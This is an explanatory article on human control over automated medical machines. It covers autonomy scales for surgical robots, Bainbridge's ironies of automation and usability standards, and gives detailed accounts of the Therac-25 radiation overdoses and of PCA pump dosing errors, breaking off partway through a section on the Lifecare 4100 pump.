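# Human Control and Automation in Medical and Surgical AI

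## What human control means in medical machines

Medical machines now do many jobs that doctors, nurses and technicians once did. Infusion pumps meter drugs into a vein, accelerators aim radiation at tumours, robots hold and move surgical instruments, and software reads scans or warns that a patient on a ward is getting worse. Engineers call it automation when a machine carries out a task, or part of one, that a person would otherwise do. Autonomy is a narrower idea, in which the machine chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Machines are often automated without being autonomous. In teleoperation, for example, a robot reproduces the movements of a surgeon at a console. Much of the motion of its arms and joints is automated, but the surgeon makes every choice about where to cut.

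Human control is a person's real ability to set the machine's goal, see what it is doing, and stop or change it in time. A stop button does not protect the patient if the nurse cannot tell that anything is wrong, or finds out only after the drug has gone in. Control therefore depends on displays, alarms, training and staffing as well as buttons.

### Why medicine raises the stakes

Some mistakes by medical machines cannot be undone. A surgeon cannot put back bone that a robot has milled away, and nobody can withdraw a dose of radiation. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sorts computer systems by how serious their mistakes can be, and medical systems fall into two of his groups. He puts medical advice in a middle group, where an alert doctor may have time to think about a recommendation or ask a colleague.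 He puts pacemakers and implanted defibrillators in a life-critical group, along with aircraft, because they must act fast and the consequences may be irreversible.

The person at risk is also seldom the person at the controls, though there are exceptions, such as people who run their own insulin pumps. A driver can feel a car swerve and grab the wheel, but a patient under general anaesthetic feels nothing and cannot object, and the surgeon cannot physically feel what the machine is doing wrong to the patient's body. Patients differ in anatomy, old scars and responses to drugs, and soft tissue shifts when an instrument touches it, so a setting that suited one patient may be wrong for the next.

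A whole career is too short a sample for one clinician to learn from experience which machines are dangerous. Suppose that a device goes dangerously wrong once in 10,000 uses, and that a surgeon uses it 200 times a year for thirty years. The chance that the surgeon never sees the fault in those 6,000 operations is (1 − 1/10,000)^6,000, or about 55 percent. A surgeon who does see it will probably see it only once, and may well put it down to bad luck.

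### One scale from human to machine

The best-known way to describe the division of work between people and machines is a scale with full human control at one end and full machine autonomy at the other. It comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people might operate the arms and sensors of underwater vehicles from a distance. Later authors condensed its long table into ten levels. At level 1 the person does everything. The computer offers a complete set of options at level 2, a shortlist at level 3 and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person objects within a set time. From level 7 upward the computer acts without waiting for the person. It reports afterwards at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only if it computes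 that a report is needed at level 9. At level 10 it acts without regard to the person.

For a hospital, the step from level 5 to level 6 is probably the largest on the scale. At level 5 the machine needs someone's approval before it does anything to the patient, but at level 6 it goes ahead unless someone stops it in time. A surgeon with both hands busy may not be able to respond quickly enough.

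Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017) proposed six levels of autonomy for medical robots in the editorial *Medical robotics*. They modeled these on the levels used for self-driving cars and offered them "to stimulate discussions".

| Level | Who does what | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | The machine follows the user's commands | A teleoperated surgical robot, including one that scales down the surgeon's hand movements |
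| 1, robot assistance | The person steers continuously while the robot guides or restrains | A robot that keeps its tool inside limits set in software |
| 2, task autonomy | The person starts a specific task and the robot carries it out | The surgeon marks where a running suture should go, and the robot sews while the surgeon watches |
| 3, conditional autonomy | The system works out strategies and the person picks or approves one | A powered artificial leg senses that its wearer wants to move and adjusts itself |
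| 4, high autonomy | The robot makes medical decisions under a qualified doctor's supervision | A "robotic resident" operates while a senior surgeon supervises |
| 5, full autonomy | The robot needs no person | A "robotic surgeon" performs an entire operation, which the editorial called science fiction |

Dental implant surgery shows the difference between Level 1 and Level 2 robots. According to *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery*, the dentist using a Level 1 robot holds the drill throughout, while the robot steadies it and limits where it can go. A Level 2 robot drills the bone itself, following a plan made before the operation, while the dentist supervises continuously. With some Level 2 robots, the dentist must first place the arm in the patient's mouth. Others move the arm to the site automatically.

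The example for Level 3 fits the level's definition badly, since the wearer of the leg never approves a strategy. Users of the scale also disagree about where machines belong on it. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, searched the records of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a medical device may go on sale, and found 49 surgical robots cleared between 2015 and 2023. They put 42 at Level 1, four at Level 2, three at Level 3 and none higher. But their scale starts at Level 1, so that level includes the teleoperated robots that Yang and colleagues put at Level 0. The FDA prefers the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices", to stress that the machines have no autonomy, yet one of the three at Level 3 mills bone for joint surgery while the surgeon watches.

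Two years later the surgeon Lenworth Jacobs (2026), in *Rapid AI Integration in Surgery Raises Safety and Governance Concerns*, wrote that robot-assisted surgery "has reached Level 4". His main example is a gallbladder removal in 2025 by a robot that had learned from surgical video. That was a research demonstration, and Jacobs names no product on sale at Level 4. The two papers probably differ because Jacobs was counting what laboratories have done, while Lee and colleagues were counting what hospitals can buy. "Level 4" in a headline could mean either, so it helps to check which is meant.

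A more basic complaint about rating autonomy with a single number is that a machine's independence can vary between functions. A machine may carry out a cut with great independence but have no say in whether to make it. As *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* explains, IEC/TR 60601-4-1, an international technical report on medical electrical equipment, therefore describes autonomy function by function, including whether the machine generates the options, selects one, executes it and monitors the result. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* calls for a similar description that also covers the human role, including who approves high-risk actions, who can override the system and who remains accountable.

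A robot's level also does not measure its danger. Lee and colleagues note that risk depends on the procedure. One of their three Level 3 robots extracts hair follicles for transplants, and a fault there probably matters less than a fault in a Level 1 robot working inside the chest. Still, robots at higher levels were more likely to have clinical test data in their records. All three Level 3 robots and three of the four at Level 2 had such data, compared with 13 of the 42 at Level 1.

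### Control and automation as separate things

Shneiderman objects to the scale that puts human control and automation at opposite ends, because he thinks automation can increase without reducing control. Surgical robots are one of his examples. Automation in the instrument lets the surgeon make a more precise incision in an organ that is hard to reach, which gives the surgeon finer control than before. He notes that even Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

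Shneiderman's alternative has two axes, automation and human control, each running from low to high. Clocks and mousetraps are low on both. Playing the piano is high in control and low in automation, and people want it that way because they value the skill itself. Shneiderman usually aims for high levels of both, especially for complex tasks that designers do not fully understand. He illustrates all four combinations of low and high with one medical example, the pain pump.

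Pacemakers have the remaining combination, high automation and low human control, which Shneiderman accepts. A pacemaker senses the heart's own beats and delivers an electrical pulse when the next beat doesn't come in time. This is a closed loop, in which a sensor reading determines the machine's next action without a person in between. At 60 beats a minute, each cycle takes one second, so nobody could approve every pulse, and a design that required approval could kill the patient. Shneiderman says that giving up human control requires extremely careful design, extensive testing, and monitoring of the devices once they are in widespread use.

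The pacemaker also shows that human control depends on the timescale, which the diagram leaves out. A cardiologist chooses the pacing rate and can change it at a later visit, so human control is low from beat to beat but fairly high from month to month. Many arguments about whether a clinician is "in control" of a machine are about which timescale matters.

Shneiderman warns against both too much automation and too much human control. His example of too much automation is the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, which relied on a single sensor. Its designers believed that the software could not fail, so they left it out of the manual, and pilots never learned how to switch to manual override. Too much human control leaves people free to make fatal mistakes. The classic remedy is an interlock, a mechanism that blocks a dangerous action unless set conditions are met. On a jet, the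 pilot cannot engage reverse thrust until a gauge in the landing gear shows that the plane is on the ground. In surgery, software can similarly define a protected zone, a region of the body that a robot's tool cannot enter. These safeguards limit the operator's control in ways that few operators would object to.

Shneiderman's handful of good examples is enough to show that control and automation need not trade off, but not how often designers can achieve both or what they must give up to do so. The examples are mostly elevators, cameras and household appliances, and he lists objective measures of control and autonomy as future work. Until those measures exist, two engineers can place the same machine in different corners of the framework, and neither can show that the other is wrong.

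### Bainbridge's objection

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examines what is left for a person to do when they remain in charge of a highly automated machine. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing about chemical plants and flight decks, but her answer still troubles anyone who proposes human oversight as a safeguard. She described a designer who regards operators as unreliable and tries to remove them. The designer automates whatever is easy to specify and leaves the operator with the rest, which amounts to watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

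Bainbridge cites laboratory studies of vigilance in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happened. An alarm can replace continuous watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making the operator keep a written log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

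A deeper difficulty is that the operator cannot verify the computer's decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable. This is because the hospital or factory installed the computer to do the job better than a person, using more variables and working faster. Bainbridge calls this monitoring "an impossible task". The problem applies fairly strongly to software that finds patterns in a scan that the radiologist cannot see.

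Taking over is harder still. Physical skill fades without use, so an experienced operator who has spent months monitoring may handle the controls like a beginner. Knowledge also becomes harder to recall when it is rarely used. The operator also lacks a current picture of the process. Bainbridge reports that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but someone who must take over at once has no time to do this. Takeovers usually happen because something has already gone wrong, when the job requires more skill than usual.

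She recommends giving operators some hands-on work in every shift, or else proper simulator practice. She also wants automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller that keeps correcting for a developing fault can hide it until nobody can recover. Where a failure unfolds within a few seconds, she recommends relying on an automatic response, and not building the process at all if no reliable response exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. This last recommendation matches Shneiderman's view of the pacemaker, though her reasoning is different.

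Bainbridge's five-page paper is an argument based on other people's studies, with no experiment of its own and no medical cases. A surgeon who watches a robot cut bone for some minutes, with the wound in view, is not much like a night-shift operator at a chemical plant, and the half-hour limit may hardly matter there. It probably matters a good deal more for a nurse with a ward full of monitors. The point about lost skill applies to medicine more easily. Yang and colleagues expected that surgeons' dexterity and basic skills might decline as robots take on more of the work. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), looking back after four decades, repeats that unskilled supervisors would not know what they were looking at and would be useless if they had to take over.

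Shneiderman concedes much of this near the end of his paper, where his list of remaining "difficult questions" includes the loss of skills that people may need when automation fails and the difficulty of staying vigilant with less and less to do. He offers no solution to either. Both problems affect his preferred corner of the diagram, because even with extensive displays and overrides, a clinician who has rarely had to intervene for a year may be unable to use them well. Researchers now call the first problem deskilling. The second is closely related to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when it is wrong or to miss what it fails to flag. Recent studies have tried to measure deskilling and automation bias in clinicians who work with AI. The effectiveness of laws that require a person to oversee medical AI depends on how strong these effects are.

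### Use error and designing for it

When a clinician and a machine together harm a patient, the medical device industry has largely stopped calling it the clinician's mistake, at least in its standards. IEC 62366-1, the international standard on usability for medical devices, uses the term "use error" instead of the older "user error". A use error is an action, or a failure to act, that leads to a result neither the user nor the manufacturer intended. The term doesn't assign fault. If a surgeon presses the cutting pedal instead of the one that seals blood vessels because the two sit side by side and feel alike through a shoe, that is a use error, and the obvious remedy is to change the pedals.

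The standard distinguishes use error from malfunction and abnormal use. If the surgeon presses the correct pedal and the machine cuts when it shouldn't, that is a malfunction. If someone deliberately defeats a safety feature in a way that no reasonable design could have prevented, that is abnormal use. The manufacturer is responsible for everything in between, including slips, memory lapses and misunderstandings by competent people who are tired or in a hurry.

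Usability engineering is the medical form of human-centered design, in which designers work from users' tasks, limits and likely mistakes, and test with those users before release. The manufacturer first writes down who will use the device, for what, and where. It then lists the mistakes those users could foreseeably make and identifies which could hurt someone. Small trials during development (formative evaluation) look for problems while the design can still change. In a final test (summative evaluation), representative users work through the hazardous scenarios with the finished design. The manufacturer should remove a hazard from the design if possible. If not, it should add a safeguard such as an interlock, and rely on warnings and training only as a last resort. Shneiderman similarly says that designers should see deadly "human mistakes" as design failures.

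Such tests are too small to catch rare errors reliably. If an error occurs once in a thousand uses and fifteen nurses each perform the task once, the chance that the error appears at all is 1 − 0.999^15, or about 1.5 percent. A test that lasts an afternoon also cannot show how a year of watching the machine work affects someone's attention or skill. The problems Bainbridge described appear after release, as do rare faults that no single surgeon sees often enough to recognise.

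### What adverse-event reports can tell

Someone therefore has to collect experience from many hospitals. In the United States, the FDA does this through a public database of adverse-event reports on medical devices, long known as MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). An adverse-event report is an unverified notice that a device malfunctioned or that a patient was harmed while it was in use. The cause can be an error in using the device as well as a broken part. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused or contributed to, and malfunctions that could do so if they happened again. Hospitals have their own reporting duties, while individual doctors and patients may report voluntarily.

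A report to the FDA does not establish that a device caused harm. The threshold for reporting is that the device *may* have contributed, and under the FDA's rules filing a report is not an admission that it did. Surgical patients are often very ill, and some would have bled or died whatever instrument the surgeon had used. The manufacturer may never get the device back to examine. Harm that a device did contribute to can also go unreported, and AI software makes this more likely. If a program fails to flag a tumour and the doctor agrees with it, there is no visible malfunction, and perhaps no one thinks to report the software.

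The reports also can't be used to calculate a rate, because the database does not record how many times each device was used. Suppose one robot has thirty injury reports and another has ten. If surgeons used the first in 300,000 operations and the second in 10,000, the first has one report per 10,000 operations and the second one per 1,000, so the robot with fewer reports has a rate ten times higher. Even this comparison assumes that hospitals are equally likely to report injuries from either robot. Many events go unreported, several people may report the same one, and a recall or a wave of lawsuits can bring in reports of injuries that are years old. An increase in reports may therefore reflect more harm, more use of the device or more attention to it.

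The reports are still useful. Similar accounts from hospitals that have never been in contact are a good reason to inspect the machine, and they may be the earliest sign of a problem. But they usually lack a record of what the machine did and what its operator saw. In *Human-Centered AI*, a 2021 essay for *Issues in Science and Technology*, Shneiderman proposed putting the equivalent of a flight data recorder in every robot, so that investigators could reconstruct failures and near misses instead of relying on what people remember.

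## The Therac-25 radiation overdoses, 1985–1987

Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25, a machine for treating cancer with radiation, gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada. Its maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), belonged to the Canadian government. The machine used no AI, but the case is important because AECL relied on software alone for safety checks that hardware had also made in earlier models, and gave operators almost no way to tell when those checks had failed.

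Most of what is known about the case comes from *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993), which draws on lawsuits, letters and government files. *Medical Devices*, a later book version of that account, notes that no official body ever investigated the accidents. The program was written by one person, who left AECL in 1986, and a lawsuit was settled before lawyers could question him. The evidence is therefore much firmer about what happened in the treatment rooms than about what happened inside the company.

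### Two beams and a turntable

The Therac-25 was a linear accelerator, a machine that drives electrons into a high-energy beam. It treated tumours near the surface with the electron beam itself. For deeper tumours, it fired the beam at a target to produce X-rays.

The X-ray mode needed roughly 100 times the electron current of the electron mode because its flattening filter absorbed most of the radiation. This cone-shaped filter evened out the dose across the treatment area. If the same beam came on without the target and filter in place, the patient would get an enormous dose.

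A rotating turntable put the right equipment between the beam and the patient. In the X-ray position it held the target, the filter and an ion chamber, which measured the dose. In the electron position it held a different ion chamber and a set of magnets that swept the narrow beam back and forth to spread it to a safe concentration. A third position, called field light, held only a mirror, which let the operator shine a lamp along the beam's path to see where the beam would land. That position had no ion chamber because nobody expected a beam there.

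The patient's safety therefore depended on the strength of the beam matching the position of the turntable.

### The decision to rely on software

AECL had built two earlier models, the Therac-6 and Therac-20, with a French company, CGR. Both could work without their computers, which only added convenience. The Therac-20 also had mechanical interlocks and independent circuits that monitored the electron beam's sweep. AECL designed the Therac-25 around the computer and decided not to duplicate all of this hardware. Software now both moved the turntable and checked that it was in position. Leveson and Turner describe this as part of a trend in which companies judged that hardware backups weren't worth the expense, or trusted software more.

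AECL's safety analysis of March 1983 was a fault tree, which starts from an accident and works backward through the failures that could cause it, with a probability for each. AECL assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and left any that remained out of the analysis. The tree listed "Computer selects wrong energy" with a probability of 10⁻¹¹, and the computer selecting the wrong mode with a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹. Judging from the assumptions, these covered only faulty components and random electronic disturbances. AECL did not justify either number.

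The extent of the software's testing is hard to assess. AECL's quality assurance manager told a meeting of users that it had been tested for 2,700 hours, but when they questioned him, he explained that he meant 2,700 hours of use.

### Six overdoses and the maker's denials

A typical single treatment is about 200 rads (the rad is a unit of absorbed radiation). A dose of 500 rads to the whole body kills about half of those exposed, but the Therac-25 patients received their overdoses over smaller areas. The figures below were estimated afterward and are rough because the dose varied enormously when different clinics re-created the faults.

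| Place and date | Estimated dose in rads | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Marietta, Georgia, June 1985 | One or two doses of 15,000–20,000 | Lost a breast and the use of her shoulder and arm |
| Hamilton, Ontario, July 1985 | 13,000–17,000 | Died of her cancer in November; would otherwise have needed a new hip |
| Yakima, Washington, December 1985 | Unknown, but probably much lower than in the 1987 accident | Skin ulcer and dead tissue, which surgeons repaired; minor disability |
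| Tyler, Texas, March 1986 | 16,500–25,000 | Paralysis; died of complications five months later |
| Tyler, Texas, April 1986 | About 25,000 in AECL's re-creation | Died three weeks later with radiation injury to the brain |
| Yakima, Washington, January 1987 | 8,000–10,000 | Died in April of complications; already had terminal cancer |

Three of the six patients died from their overdoses.

The Marietta patient felt a "red-hot sensation" and told the technician that the machine had burned her. The technician said this was impossible. The hospital's physicist, Tim Still, asked AECL whether the machine could deliver electrons without spreading the beam, and three days later the company's engineers told him it could not. AECL did not investigate, even after the patient sued in November 1985.

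AECL investigated the Hamilton accident but could not reproduce the fault. It suspected one of the three small switches that indicated the turntable's position. It changed the switch system and told hospitals that the new design was safer by "at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times, but admitted in its report to the FDA that it could not be sure of the cause. A consultant for the Hamilton clinic recommended a separate device to measure the turntable's position, and Canadian regulators asked for one in November 1985, but AECL did not fit one at that time.

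The claim of a 100,000-fold improvement misled staff at Yakima, where a patient developed a striped burn on her hip that December. The staff looked into several explanations and X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. When they asked AECL, it replied that the damage "could not have been produced by any malfunction of the Therac-25" and that there had apparently been no similar injuries. The hospital's physicist later wrote that the staff had ruled out an overdose because the manufacturer had just made the machine so much safer.

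Hospitals had little other information to rely on. US rules required manufacturers to report serious injuries to the FDA, but hospitals had no such duty until Congress changed the law in 1990. Leveson and Turner cite a government study that found the FDA knew of less than 1 percent of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals.

### Tyler: a quick edit at the keyboard

On March 21, 1986, a man came to the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler for 180 rads of electrons to his upper back. The operator typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, a common slip because most treatments used X-rays. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed the return key several times to keep the other values. The screen showed that the settings were "verified" and the beam was ready, so she turned it on. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54". She pressed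 "P" to proceed, and it stopped again with the same message.

The first beam felt to the patient like an electric shock or hot coffee on his back. He was getting up to find help when the operator pressed the key, and the second beam hit him. He then went to the door and pounded on it.

AECL's engineers spent a day testing the machine and could not reproduce the malfunction. According to Leveson and Turner, one reportedly said that the Therac-25 could not overdose a patient. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, recalled being told that AECL knew of no such accidents, though the company knew about the one in Hamilton. The engineers suggested an electrical fault, but an outside firm found none, and the hospital put the machine back into service on April 7. Four days later the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who felt "fire" on the side of his face.

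Hager took the machine out of use and worked to reproduce the fault with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed. They found that it depended on how fast she had edited the prescription. Hager had to practise before he could type quickly enough to trigger Malfunction 54 at will. An AECL engineer called the next day and said he couldn't reproduce it. He succeeded only after Hager explained that speed mattered.

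AECL's later description of the software allows the sequence to be reconstructed:

1. The operator entered "x" and moved down to the command line at the bottom of the screen. The software recorded that data entry was complete.
2. One routine read the prescription and chose the beam settings for X-rays. It then started to set the magnets that bend the beam, which took about eight seconds.
3. Within those eight seconds, the operator went back up, changed "x" to "e" and returned to the command line.
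4. The software was supposed to look for edits while it set the magnets. But it did so only while a certain flag was on, and it switched that flag off after the first of several delays. It missed the edit and kept the X-ray settings.
5. Another routine, running at the same time, did pick up the change and moved the turntable to the electron position.
6. No part of the software compared the two. The screen showed the corrected prescription, and the beam came on at X-ray strength with no target or filter in its path.

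Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on the order in which events finish. A slower typist would not have triggered it, so the operator's skill made the accident more likely. A change AECL made before it installed the first machine also raised the risk. Operators had complained that entering a treatment plan took too long, so the company let them copy values by pressing return instead of retyping them.

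### Yakima: a counter that returned to zero

The January 1987 accident at Yakima had a different cause. The operator had moved the turntable to the field-light position to check the patient's alignment. He then gave a "set" command, either on a hand control or at the console, which should have moved the turntable to the X-ray position.

While the machine waited for setup to finish, the software ran its setup routine several hundred times. Each pass added one to a counter called Class3. A second routine read this counter and skipped its check of the turntable if the value was zero.

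The counter occupied one byte, so it could count only to 255. The next increment returned it to zero, which made the software skip the check on every 256th pass. The operator gave the command on one of those passes. The full beam came on with the table still in the field-light position, struck the mirror and scattered onto the patient.

AECL repaired the fault by changing the program to set the counter to a fixed number on each pass instead of adding one.

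Ordinary testing was unlikely to find either fault. Ed Miller, an FDA official who worked on the case, pointed out that both required an operator to act within a very short time, and that the machines had run for thousands of hours without an accident. Miller also thought that the Yakima fault had probably caused the Hamilton overdose. If he was right, AECL's repairs in the autumn of 1985 did not address the cause. Nobody can now establish which errors caused the first three accidents.

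### What the operator could see

The operator at Tyler had only part of human control as defined earlier, because the operator had a stop button but could not see what the machine was doing. The machine displayed malfunctions as numbers from 1 to 64, which the operator's manual did not explain. A sheet on the side of the machine described number 54 as a "dose input 2" error. An AECL technician later testified that this meant the dose was either too high or too low.

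The dose display misleadingly showed 6 units delivered out of the 202 the operator had requested, when the patient had just received around a hundred times his prescribed dose. The concentrated beam had saturated the ion chambers, exceeding the limit of what they could measure, so they gave a low reading. The operator sat outside the shielded room and depended on a camera and an intercom to monitor the patient, but that day the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken.

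Operators had also learned from experience to ignore the warnings. A therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, all attributed to doses that were too low. After a "treatment pause", the operator could press "P" up to five times before the machine required a full reset. One operator involved in an overdose testified that she had become insensitive to malfunctions, and that she had heard about "so many safety mechanisms" in training that an overdose seemed virtually impossible. Psychologists use the term habituation for this fading response to a signal that repeatedly proves harmless. It recurred decades later on hospital wards as alert fatigue with warning software.

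Pressing "P" was reasonable because the key had always been harmless before and the display indicated that the patient still needed most of the dose.

Leveson and Turner nevertheless call the interface "really a side issue". That is fair for the first exposure at Tyler, which lasted less than a second. No operator could have reacted in time, however clear the message, and Bainbridge recommended an automatic response for this kind of failure. But it seems too dismissive of repeat exposures. For the 1987 Yakima accident, AECL estimated 4,000 to 5,000 rads per attempt, so pressing "P" roughly doubled the dose. At Hamilton the operator tried five times. If the attempts contributed equally to the estimated total, the first delivered only about 3,000 rads. A machine that required a full reset after any dose fault would probably have injured both patients less severely. Canadian regulators had asked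 for that change in November 1985, and AECL responded by reducing the retries allowed from five to three.

### The corrections

AECL first responded to the Tyler fault on April 15, 1986, when it wrote to hospitals telling them to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and tape over its contacts. The FDA objected that the letter did not describe the defect or its dangers. On May 2, the FDA declared the machine defective and demanded a correction plan.

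The plan took more than a year and five revisions, partly because the FDA kept asking for test plans and software documents that AECL was slow to produce or did not have. Clinics kept treating patients in the meantime. The second Yakima overdose happened while the changes were yet to be installed, and an AECL manager said the changes would have prevented it. In February 1987 the FDA and its Canadian counterpart had AECL advise hospitals to stop routine use of the machine, and this advice stood until August.

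The most important corrections added hardware that did not depend on the program:

- A circuit shut the beam off after a single pulse that was too strong. The old arrangement needed three high readings in a row, which took about 0.3 seconds.
- A potentiometer, a simple electrical position sensor, measured the turntable's position independently. This was the device that the Hamilton consultant had recommended in September 1985.
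- A hardware interlock blocked the beam unless the turntable was in the correct place.

AECL also replaced the numbered codes with meaningful messages, and any interruption involving the dose now required a full reset. Miller wrote that the FDA could not be certain it had found every software problem, but he was confident that the new safety features would prevent a catastrophe if another problem appeared.

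### Was it a software bug?

It is reasonable to blame the software for the overdoses at Tyler and Yakima. Hager and AECL both reproduced the Tyler fault, and without the coding error the two patients there would have received their normal treatment. The explanation for Yakima is also specific and fits the evidence.

The Therac-20 contained the same software error as the Therac-25 at Tyler, but there it hurt nobody. At the University of Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger had noticed that his Therac-20 blew fuses and tripped breakers whenever a new class of students began to use it, sometimes three times a week. After the Tyler accidents, he experimented and found that the students' unusual ways of editing prescriptions set off the same bug. Independent hardware circuits kept the beam from turning on, so the bug was only a nuisance. On the Therac-25, which lacked this protection, it was fatal.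 The two models differed in other ways, so this was not a controlled experiment, but it is about as close to one as accident history offers.

The order of events also suggests that the bug was not the full explanation. AECL announced a repair after Hamilton and another after Tyler, and a further overdose followed each time. Leveson and Turner argue that if software error were the cause, the only remedies would be perfect software, which is impossible, or no software at all. They give a broader explanation, in which AECL was overconfident in its program, left out independent interlocks and handled reports of injuries badly.

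The evidence is strongest for the missing interlocks, because of the Therac-20, but different accidents called for different interlocks. A separate turntable sensor would probably have prevented the 1987 Yakima accident, where the turntable was in the wrong position. It might not have helped at Tyler, where the turntable was correctly set for electrons but the beam was too strong. That accident called for a check on the beam itself. The clinic in Vancouver had already added an interlock that checked the current from the electron gun, and AECL called it redundant.

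AECL's poor handling of reports is also well documented. Before the first Tyler accident, it had received Still's question, the Hamilton injury report, a lawsuit and a letter from Yakima, yet it told the later hospitals that nothing similar had happened. A proper investigation might not have found the bug, since AECL's engineers repeatedly failed to reproduce faults, but the company could have warned users without knowing the cause. The evidence that AECL was overconfident comes mainly from the 1983 fault tree and the company's letters. These show what AECL was willing to put in writing, but not whether its engineers had private doubts.

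Leveson and Turner advised engineers not to remove standard hardware interlocks when they add computer control. Three decades after the accidents, Leveson (2017) found in *The Therac-25* that where engineers still used hardware backups, software often controlled them. Such a backup can fail along with the program it is meant to guard against. The same problem applies to the interlocks on drug pumps.

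## Drug pumps and devices that set their own doses, 1990s–2026

In patient-controlled analgesia (PCA), a patient presses a button and a pump delivers a dose of pain medicine, usually morphine or another opioid, into a vein. The doctor's order contains three main numbers. The demand dose is the amount the pump gives for each press. The lockout interval is the time after a dose during which further presses do nothing. The hourly limit caps the total dose, often over four hours instead of one.

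The lockout and the limit are interlocks, but weaker than the hardware interlocks that AECL left out of the Therac-25. The pump's software uses the same numbers to calculate the dose and enforce the limits, so if a nurse enters one incorrectly, both the dose and the limits can be wrong.

Sleepiness also helps protect patients from an overdose. Too much of an opioid can stop a person's breathing, but it usually makes them sleepy first, and a sleeping patient doesn't press the button. This safeguard fails when someone else presses the button. In an exchange of letters in an anaesthesia journal, the anaesthesiologist John Doyle listed relatives pressing the button for a sleepy patient among the hazards of PCA (Lederer, Benzer and colleagues, 2003, *Programming errors from patient-controlled analgesia*).

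### Four designs for pain relief

Shneiderman uses pain relief to illustrate the four combinations of human control and automation in his framework.

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **Low human control** | A drip bag regularly delivers a fixed amount of morphine | A machine chooses doses from the time of day, the patient's activity and body sensors |
| **High human control** | The patient squeezes a trigger, with a lockout of 6 to 10 minutes and a total limit over 1 to 4 hours | The patient squeezes a trigger, and software chooses a suitable dose from sensor readings and facts about the patient and disease |

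Shneiderman points out that the self-dosing machine's sensors can't measure how much pain the patient feels. Ordinary patient-controlled analgesia (PCA) avoids this problem by letting the patient decide when to ask for another dose.

Shneiderman prefers the fourth design, which also explains to patients why the pump limits their medicine. Staff in a hospital control centre would watch hundreds of pumps, deal with power failures and review records of the pumps' use. He describes this as a goal and reports no trial of it. Patients would also lose some control, since they would choose when to ask for a dose while software chose how much to give. Because most pumps would be working normally most of the time, the control centre staff would have the monitoring job that Bainbridge thought people did badly.

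### How a wrong concentration defeats the limits

A PCA pump pushes out liquid, so it must convert milligrams of drug into millilitres. It divides the dose by the concentration that the nurse entered. If the nurse entered the wrong concentration, the patient receives

dose delivered = dose ordered × (true concentration ÷ entered concentration)

Suppose the order is for 1 mg per press, and the nurse sets the pump for 1 mg/mL but loads a 5 mg/mL syringe. Each press delivers 1 mL, which contains 5 mg, but the screen shows 1 mg. With a limit of 30 mg in four hours, the pump would allow 30 presses and deliver 150 mg before it stopped. The lockout would still enforce the wait between doses, but each dose would be five times the ordered amount.

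| Entered concentration | True concentration | Delivered for each "1 mg" press |
|---|---|---|
| 1 mg/mL | 1 mg/mL | 1 mg |
| 1 mg/mL | 5 mg/mL | 5 mg |
| 0.1 mg/mL | 1 mg/mL | 10 mg |
| 0.1 mg/mL | 5 mg/mL | 50 mg |
| 5 mg/mL | 1 mg/mL | 0.2 mg |

An interlock can limit only the quantities it can measure. This pump could count presses, minutes and millilitres but could not detect what was in the syringe. Range checks, which reject impossible numbers, do not help either, because 1 mg/mL is an ordinary concentration.

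A healthy 19-year-old woman probably died from this error after a caesarean section. Her doctor ordered 2 mg of morphine per press, with a six-minute lockout and a four-hour limit of 30 mg. The hospital's 1 mg/mL cassettes were unavailable, so a nurse loaded a 5 mg/mL cassette into an Abbott Lifecare 4100 PCA Plus II pump. On the ward, a second nurse checked the dose, lockout and limit, but not the concentration. She had no key to open the pump and did not read the cassette's label.

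That evening a nurse found the patient snoring loudly and couldn't wake her. The pump showed that she had received 20 mg. The nurse considered the patient's vital signs normal and did nothing more. Half an hour later the patient had no pulse. The cassette had lost 23 of its 30 mL, which at 5 mg/mL would be 115 mg of morphine.

The evidence that someone misprogrammed the pump is strong but indirect. The pump's memory held the last 200 events, much like the flight recorder Shneiderman later proposed for robots, but the hospital kept the pump in service and nobody recovered the record. Testers could locate only 75 of the hospital's 76 pumps, and they found no fault in those that could explain the overdose. The nurse who programmed the pump had done so at least 50 times a year since 1996 without problems, so inexperience is an unlikely explanation.

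In the letters that Lederer and colleagues published about the case, Jonathan Lamb argued that the main lesson was the nurse's response to a patient who was snoring and could not be woken. He has a point, since that is an emergency in anyone receiving morphine, whatever the pump shows. But the display also made the emergency harder to recognise, because 20 mg was well within the limit. The Therac-25 had shown a similarly reassuring dose of 6 units after a massive overdose.

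### The argument over the low default

The Lifecare 4100 had about three-quarters of the US PCA market, and its design was publicly disputed in 2000. Kim Vicente, a University of Toronto engineer who had studied the pump for eight years, objected to its default drug concentration in *Point-Counterpoint on PCA Pump Safety* (2000). In one of the two configurations that hospitals could activate themselves, the default was 0.1 mg/mL, the lowest available for morphine. A nurse could accept it or change it with the arrow keys.

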